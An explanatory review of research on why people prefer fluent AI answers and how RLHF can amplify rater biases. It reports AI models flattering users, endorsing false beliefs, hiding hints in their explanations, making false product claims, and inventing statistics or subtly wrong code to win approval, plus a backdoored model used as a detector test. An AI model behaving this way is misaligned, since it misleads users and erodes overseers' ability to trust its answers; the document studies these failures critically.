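In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A patient could easily find GPT-3's reply reasonable, even though it misses the doctor's point. But the results of the whole study can't show how much of the preference came from GPT-3's fluent writing and how much from the doctors' careless writing.

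Acceptance of bad advice also varies from case to case. *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice, found that most participants accepted accurate answers. They were sceptical of some inaccurate answers but accepted others.

### How good was the human answer?

Results in other medical studies have varied widely with the quality of the human answers. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, 224 people compared an AI answer of about 290 words with a human answer of about 55. Three physiotherapists had rated the AI answer as more accurate and far more comprehensive, so there was good reason to prefer it. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* found that 17% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery were incorrect or missed key information, compared with 5% of chatbots' answers.

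The result was the opposite in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' advice about medicines with ChatGPT's. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each preferred the physicians' answer in at least 97% of 70 cases. The expert found factual errors in 17% of the physicians' answers and 56% of ChatGPT's. The three evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better but much less on which answers contained errors.

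The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* similarly reports that judges often find AI answers to general questions more complete and helpful than physicians' answers, but that physicians match or beat AI on some specialised questions.

### Physicians who could check the sources

An AI's explanation can look like medical reasoning while leaving out what led to the answer, so reading it may not help people catch errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 medical exam questions, adding a false hint about which option was correct. GPT-5 followed the hint 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time.

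Citations let readers check an AI's answer against outside sources. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In their experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

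CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
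| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Still, a supporting source was a sensible cue, and a more reliable one than many of those that misled judges of online profiles. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others.

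The counts in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it, although they had instructions to judge the two separately. The experiment also had no competing human adviser, so it measures when physicians trust AI advice but not whether they trust it more than a colleague's.

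### True and false tweets

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The 220 tweets covered subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the other half, with equal numbers of true and false tweets in each group.

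| Author | True tweets judged true | False tweets judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% |

The false positive rate was three percentage points higher for GPT-3, a small but statistically reliable difference. The table suggests that people were more inclined to believe GPT-3's tweets whether or not they were true. This is a simpler reading than the one the title suggests, that GPT-3 is better at both informing and misleading. Calculated from these averages, d′ for telling true tweets from false ones is about 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets and 2.0 for the human ones, so people were, if anything, slightly better at it when GPT-3 was the author.

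Since GPT-3's tweets were no truer than the human ones, their advantage must have come from how they were written. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to read. Participants took about 21 seconds to judge a true tweet by GPT-3 and 29 seconds for one by a person, and tweet length did not explain the difference. But the researchers had also discarded GPT-3's tweets that were not true or false as instructed, including 22 of its 102 attempts at disinformation. Clearer human tweets might also have done just as well as GPT-3's.

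Participants could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from real ones. They called 63% of each human, for a d′ of zero. They recognised only 37% of GPT-3's tweets as AI-written because they favoured the answer "human", not because their discrimination was below chance.

### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can test an answer, so they should be harder to fool. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found errors in 52% of its answers. The free version ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so these results describe an older model.

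In one case, the upload area on someone's web page was not appearing. ChatGPT gave advice such as setting the file path, while the human answerer pointed out that the page's code was missing an identifier.

The researchers then had 12 programmers, mostly students, compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow. Each had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

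The 12 participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5), more concise and more useful. They correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time. Still, when an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time. Seven participants blamed ChatGPT's thorough, logical-looking explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Familiarity with the topic made no measurable difference, though a difference would have been hard to detect with so few people.

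Kabir and colleagues also report that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong, but this is weak evidence that the programmers were drawn to errors. The researchers had chosen eight questions, and ChatGPT had answered five of them wrong, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong even if participants had ignored correctness. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so chance could easily account for the difference.

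These programmers generally thought the human answers were better, so weak human answers can't explain why they missed so many errors. The misses are fairly direct evidence that a wrong answer can sound right even to people who could test it. According to Kabir and colleagues, participants had the most trouble when checking meant running the code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Participants could have done both, but it would have taken time.

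Another way to check answers is to see how well people can use them. In *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023), participants using ChatGPT wrote much better code for algorithm problems than those using Stack Overflow, averaging 38.7 against 5.0. They also did better on tasks involving software libraries but worse at debugging, so whether a programmer was right to prefer ChatGPT depended on the task. Stack Overflow had few relevant answers for the algorithm and library tasks, which made it a weak baseline for both.

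### Research ideas on paper

An expert reading a research proposal can't run it to see if it works. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. They also built a system around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics. The system removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas per topic, then ranked these and kept the best.

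A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers could not judge them by their prose. Then 79 expert reviewers, who didn't know the sources, scored the proposals from 1 to 10. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas, and the difference held up in every analysis. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, though less reliably. They scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and about the same overall, and chance could explain both differences.

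*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises this early work as showing that AI ideas seem highly novel but are often less feasible or less well grounded. That summary slightly overstates what these feasibility scores show.

The human ideas were probably not their writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, close to the middle. The AI system had chosen from about 200 candidates. The reviewers also agreed poorly. When the researchers divided them into two groups, one group's best and worst quarter of ideas matched the other group's scores 56% of the time. Random scores would match 50% of the time, and the same measure gave 66% for reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

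### The same ideas after someone had tried them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, assigned at random within each person's preferred topics. Participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing whether an idea came from a human or an AI.

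| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, after execution | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower after execution, because their scores fell by one to two points while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. The difference between the AI and human changes was statistically reliable on all four measures.

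The final ranking is less certain. The human ideas' lead was statistically significant on most measures when the researchers counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. When they averaged the reviews of each project, chance could explain the lead.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to come down on a second measurement. The AI ideas in the follow-up had started with higher scores for expected effectiveness than AI ideas in the original study as a whole (6.00 against 5.48), while the human ideas had started with lower scores than human ideas as a whole (4.83 against 5.10). If both gaps were due to luck, correcting for them would shrink the difference between the AI and human drops in effectiveness from 1.8 points to about one, which is still large.

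Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. People working on AI ideas spent less time (94 hours, against 113 for human ideas), but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the proposals.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the proposals had done well. A proposal has no results, so reviewers had to imagine them, and often assumed success. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

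Reviewers had also given credit for ambitious plans. One AI proposal promised a study with native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The person carrying it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way, and none of the human ideas did. But even without those six, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

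The drop in novelty is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Reviewers of the proposals may have confused novelty with general promise, since their scores for novelty and excitement correlated at 0.72. Their overall scores barely correlated with feasibility. In most cases, scores before and after execution were only weakly related, and the AI ideas with the highest excitement scores before execution tended to score lower on excitement afterwards.

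The follow-up can separate the three explanations better than the other studies because reviewers scored the same AI and human ideas before and after a real test. If the AI ideas had been better, their lead should have survived. Weak human ideas could explain why the AI proposals led, but not why the lead disappeared, since the human ideas were the same both times. The AI ideas seem to have gained much of their lead by sounding better on paper. The follow-up can't show how the AI ideas would have compared with the researchers' best ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too old for the scores to be much evidence about current systems.

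Having people carry out every idea would be far too expensive, so Si and colleagues suggest training a model on papers with known results to predict how well a new idea will work. Its predictions could then serve as a reward when training systems that generate ideas. The model would learn from experimental results rather than from how promising reviewers found the proposals.

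## How raters' preferences enter a trained model

Raters in RLHF have a wider effect than a reviewer who overrates one research proposal, because they influence every answer the model later gives. Training can also turn their mild preference for some feature into a strong tendency in the model. The mathematics shows how this can happen, and several experiments suggest when it does.

### From choices to scores

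Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the mathematics of RLHF. Developers start with a model that has already learned from examples how to answer requests, and raters choose between pairs of its answers. The reward model's score for each answer, r, has to account for these choices through the Bradley–Terry rule, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

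$$P(\text{raters choose } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

How often raters choose each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2.

In an invented example, raters value correctness at 1 and an assured tone at 1.5. A plain correct answer therefore scores 1 and an assured wrong answer scores 1.5, so raters choose the wrong answer 62% of the time. The developers see only the choices, but they can calculate the 0.5 gap between the two scores from them, because the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38 is about 0.5. With enough data, the reward model will learn that gap and score the wrong answer higher.

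### From scores to a model

The developers next train the model to produce answers with high scores. If they did only that, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, since the scores are reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single request, training tries to maximise

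$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The coefficient β sets the weight of this second sum.

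The solution takes only a few steps, which Rafailov and colleagues and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) both set out. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms under the fraction line don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, makes them probabilities and changes the sum only by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between π and these new probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best possible model is

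$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). In the example, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.5/β). The table shows how often the trained model gives the wrong answer, assuming the plain correct answer is the only alternative.

| β | Wrong answer starts at 50% | Wrong answer starts at 10% |
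|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it gives the wrong answer as often as raters chose it. A smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference, because training optimizes for a high score rather than for matching how divided they were. The model can therefore end up with a strong preference even if no rater had one.

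Developers can get a similar result without further training by drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If assured wrong answers score highest and make up half of the model's output, this method will select one 75% of the time with two draws and 94% of the time with four. Jakesch and colleagues obtained their most human-seeming profiles in much the same way, by keeping those that a model of judges' verdicts scored highest. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same solution as training with one, so it doesn't protect against this problem.

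The example leaves out answers that are both assured and correct, which would score 2.5. Suppose the starting model gives plain correct, plain wrong, assured correct and assured wrong answers equally often. With a β of 0.25, the trained model would give the assured correct answer 98% of the time, and its share of wrong answers would fall from 50% to 2%. So a preference for an assured tone does the most harm where the model can't be both assured and correct, either because it doesn't know the answer or because the honest answer is uncertain or unwelcome.

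### Does an assured tone hide errors?

The raters in the example like an assured tone for its own sake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that real raters may also miss the errors in an assured answer. Hosking and colleagues had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Paid raters marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The models are now old, but few later studies have measured the effect so directly.

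| Hidden instruction | Raters marked a factual error | Hosking and colleagues found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained at least as many errors as the cautious ones, but raters marked fewer errors in them. Raters could have caught more, since their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The separate check for actual errors covered only about 60 answers of each kind, too few to show that authoritative answers were less accurate, and the people doing it knew the purpose of the study. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance.

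Raters' general impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its factual accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to a different question, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though an answer's truth doesn't depend on the question.

Other raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), though this doesn't show which caused which. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it is weak because the models differed in many other ways. Hosking's coauthors Blunsom and Bartolo worked at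 Cohere.

### How firm are raters' preferences?

The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that raters have preferences and that their choices reveal them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test how firmly raters hold those preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the explanation gave no sign that the person had noticed.

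One participant chose a hedged but sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected answer, which flatly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is not an error rate for training data. Real developers don't swap answers, and the experiment's swaps came after the choice, so the original choice would still have gone into the data. Some people may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, often only in a questionnaire at the end. The experiment does show that raters' explanations are a poor check on their choices. It also suggests that many choices were close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

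Random choices should be less harmful than biased ones, because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Wu tested this by reversing a fixed share of the labels in the data used to train reward models. With 10% reversed, a model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell by less than one percentage point, though its scores separated good answers from bad ones less clearly. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random errors can apparently weaken what a reward model learns about content more than what it learns about superficial features.

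Some inconsistency in people's ratings is not random. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person rated an AI's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version of the same request a 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

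The less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. They treat this as a sign that unstable answers distort the result in one direction. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without having thought carefully, which could produce the same pattern. They did not test whether removing the inconsistent raters leads to a better model. They also accept that many choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer reflect real preferences.

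### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what a model told people before and after training on approval. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The model, Llama-3-8b, played a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The customer could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of the products' features. The researchers prepared 1,200 cases in which the cheapest product had the feature, 1,200 in which it didn't, and 1,200 in which the table didn't say.

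| The table says the product | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| (Nothing either way) | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These results match the formula's prediction. Training made the assistant more accurate when the pleasing answer was also true, but mostly produced false or unfounded claims when no truthful answer would please the customer. The assistant still seemed to have retained the facts. When Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test what it treated as true, its answers had changed much less than its claims to customers. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

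No human rater took part in this training. The models came from an earlier experiment by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which another language model played the customer and judged the service. One hundred people who used an assistant trained this way were also satisfied at first, giving it an average of 3.74 out of 5 straight after deciding what to buy. The average fell to 2.65 once the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. Their early ratings were not reliably related to how good their decisions were.

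The shopping setting also favoured this result, because the researchers prevented customers from checking what the assistant told them. Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether training on approval makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch, though other researchers dispute their experiment.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this preference makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Starting from the same solution for the best possible model, they found that sycophancy on a given request increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(reward/β) than correcting answers, with both averages taken over what the starting model would write.

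If β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to comparing average rewards. With a smaller β, the exponential weights the highest scores very heavily, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can outweigh many corrections that score better on average. Light training may therefore reduce sycophancy while heavier training with the same reward model increases it. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers in which the starting model agrees. A model that almost never endorses the false belief therefore tends to change little, unless the reward strongly favours the few answers that do.

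Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the log-odds of raters preferring agreement are positive on average. A simple majority of choices is not enough. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. Most choices favour agreement, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few clear and convincing corrections in the data can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

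Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selection made the chosen answers more sycophantic as N grew, while on the rest it made them less sycophantic. Because the reward models favoured correction on most questions, a developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the questions where they scored agreement higher.

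The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which no developer has. The researchers also told the model whether to agree, so the test answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction. The best-of-N results avoid this second problem, and the direction of change still matched the prediction.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A well-known case involved feedback from users instead of paid raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

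OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to relying too heavily on short-term feedback.

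Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The standard automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. A trial based on whether users like a model is a poor way to catch one that has learned to please them, since the training and the test reward the same thing.

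Paid raters usually compare two answers to a stranger's request using written guidelines, and the developer can train them and check their work. Users press a button when they choose to, usually to rate a single answer, and apply their own standards. Because they wrote the request, any mistake of fact or belief in it that an answer corrects is their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models will favour agreement more when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, partly because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief expressed in it.

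Users also have some advantages. They know what they wanted, and someone who has just run a piece of code knows whether it worked. OpenAI still says the button data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user may give it before acting on the advice.

The case fits the theory but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures that would separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

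### When raters' preferences do less harm

If assured answers are more often correct, raters who favour them will usually choose well, and the reward model will learn something useful. An experienced doctor, for example, may sound sure for good reason. But training can destroy this connection. Before training in the shopping experiment, the table of features supported 73% of the assistant's claims that the cheapest product had the feature. After training, it supported only 39%. A customer who had good reason to trust such claims before training would have been wrong to keep trusting them. Developers can limit this problem by collecting new ratings as the model changes, if raters can notice that the cue is no longer reliable.

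Training exaggerates whatever preference raters have, including a preference for correct answers. Suppose an answer key leads the raters in the invented example to value correctness at 3 instead of 1. They would then choose the assured wrong answer only 18% of the time. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, after training it would give the wrong one 18% of the time with a β of 1, 5% with 0.5 and 0.2% with 0.25.

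Liang and colleagues tried something close to this with the shopping assistant. They trained another version on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. One hundred people gave this version 3.69 out of 5 before they knew the outcome and 3.71 afterwards. Its regret rate (how often people wanted to return what they had bought) was 23%, compared with 64% for the version trained on immediate ratings, although the two had looked equally good at first. The method requires a realistic simulation of the outcome, which is easier to produce for a television purchase than for career advice.

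Automatic checks can remove the rater's taste. A developer can reward a program for passing its tests, or a proof for satisfying a proof checker, and a confident tone doesn't raise the score in either case. Shapira and colleagues point out that any remaining bias would come from a badly specified check, such as a set of tests that lets faulty code through. Developers already use such rewards widely in mathematics and programming, so the argument about raters applies less to those subjects than it once did. It still applies to much of what people ask a model, where raters must judge, for example, whether a response to bad news is kind enough or a request is too dangerous to fulfil. Ghafouri and colleagues found some of their least stable ratings on requests that might be dangerous.

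## A disputed experiment on training for human approval

If human judges approve some wrong answers, training a model for their approval could make its mistakes harder to catch without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this happened in all three versions of an experiment with human judges and an answer key. Other researchers later found serious faults in the training, and the two sides disagree about how much of the result still holds.

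### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of how good an answer is. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. The human verdict is whether a judge with limited time thinks the answer is correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human verdict, such as a reward model's score.

If the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judges, the model may learn to get more of its answers approved without getting more of them right. This is harder than fooling a reward model alone, because the tricks must also work on people whose judgments the model was never trained on.

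Wen and colleagues call this U-Sophistry, for "unintended". Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by using rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues call that I-Sophistry, for "intended". They say that their own training followed standard practice. Critics dispute this claim, and much of the paper's importance depends on it.

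### Two tasks and three training rewards

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people in earlier testing. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

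The models were Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs, both small and now old. They first learned to imitate human-written examples. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with one of three rewards:

- The task-specific reward for questions came from a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, most of them collected for an earlier experiment on debate.
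- The general reward for questions came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own requests.
- The programming reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests, because there was too little human data to train a reward model.

The programming reward was based on a pilot study in which judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward correlated with judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

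The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance website Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 students, but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in practice rounds, including people who simply agreed with the model. The readers had three minutes per question, far too little to read the whole 5,000-token passage, so they had to search it for the relevant part. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and no judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

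### What changed after training

True correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
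| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it got wrong.

The 58.5% error rate suggests that these judges had become worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rate counts "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer. Judges also became more confident in their mistakes after the model's training, more often marking wrong answers to questions as certainly right and wrong programs as probably right.

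Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of judges in the first setup, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people either. The evidence is statistically weakest for programming, where a test comparing each judge's error rates gave a p-value of 0.049 with only ten judges.

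Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on true correctness and had people judge a sample of 160 problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the extra persuasiveness came from the imperfect rewards and not from further training itself.

### How wrong answers persuaded people

The question-answering model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about the British and Australian economies, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

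The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even judges who looked them up. Its arguments were more consistent too. Before training, the model had started one argument by defending option A and ended it by defending option B, so judges could easily reject it.

Something similar happened with programs. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give every customer change. The untrained model's program tried to read a customer before the first one in the queue, an error that judges knew to look for. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it passed all five of the judge's tests. On another problem, judges recognized that the untrained model's program was wrong, but not the trained model's, even though the first passed 58.3% of the official tests and the second only 26.8%. The trained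 model's wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer separately named parts, so judges relied more on their own simple tests.

These judges had been using sensible cues, since a contradictory argument or a program that fails a simple test is probably wrong. Training removed many of these cues without correcting the errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but did little better than guessing on their own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. The result doesn't show that the model lacks an internal signal distinguishing its sound answers from its misleading ones.

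### The missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) began as a plan by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll to build on the experiment using AI feedback. They first reran the question-answering setup with the general reward and saw the same pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

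When they read the code, they found that it cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it estimated that 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. With the full text, GPT-4o chose the right answer at least 92% of the time, which supports its estimates.

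The reward model scored each argument without access to the story. It had only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the story supported it. For most questions, the model in training couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the obvious way to get a higher score was to argue more persuasively for a guess.

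Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Their training curve shows a larger rise, from 36% to 70%, but 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Some of that larger rise probably came from the model learning to finish its answers in the required format.

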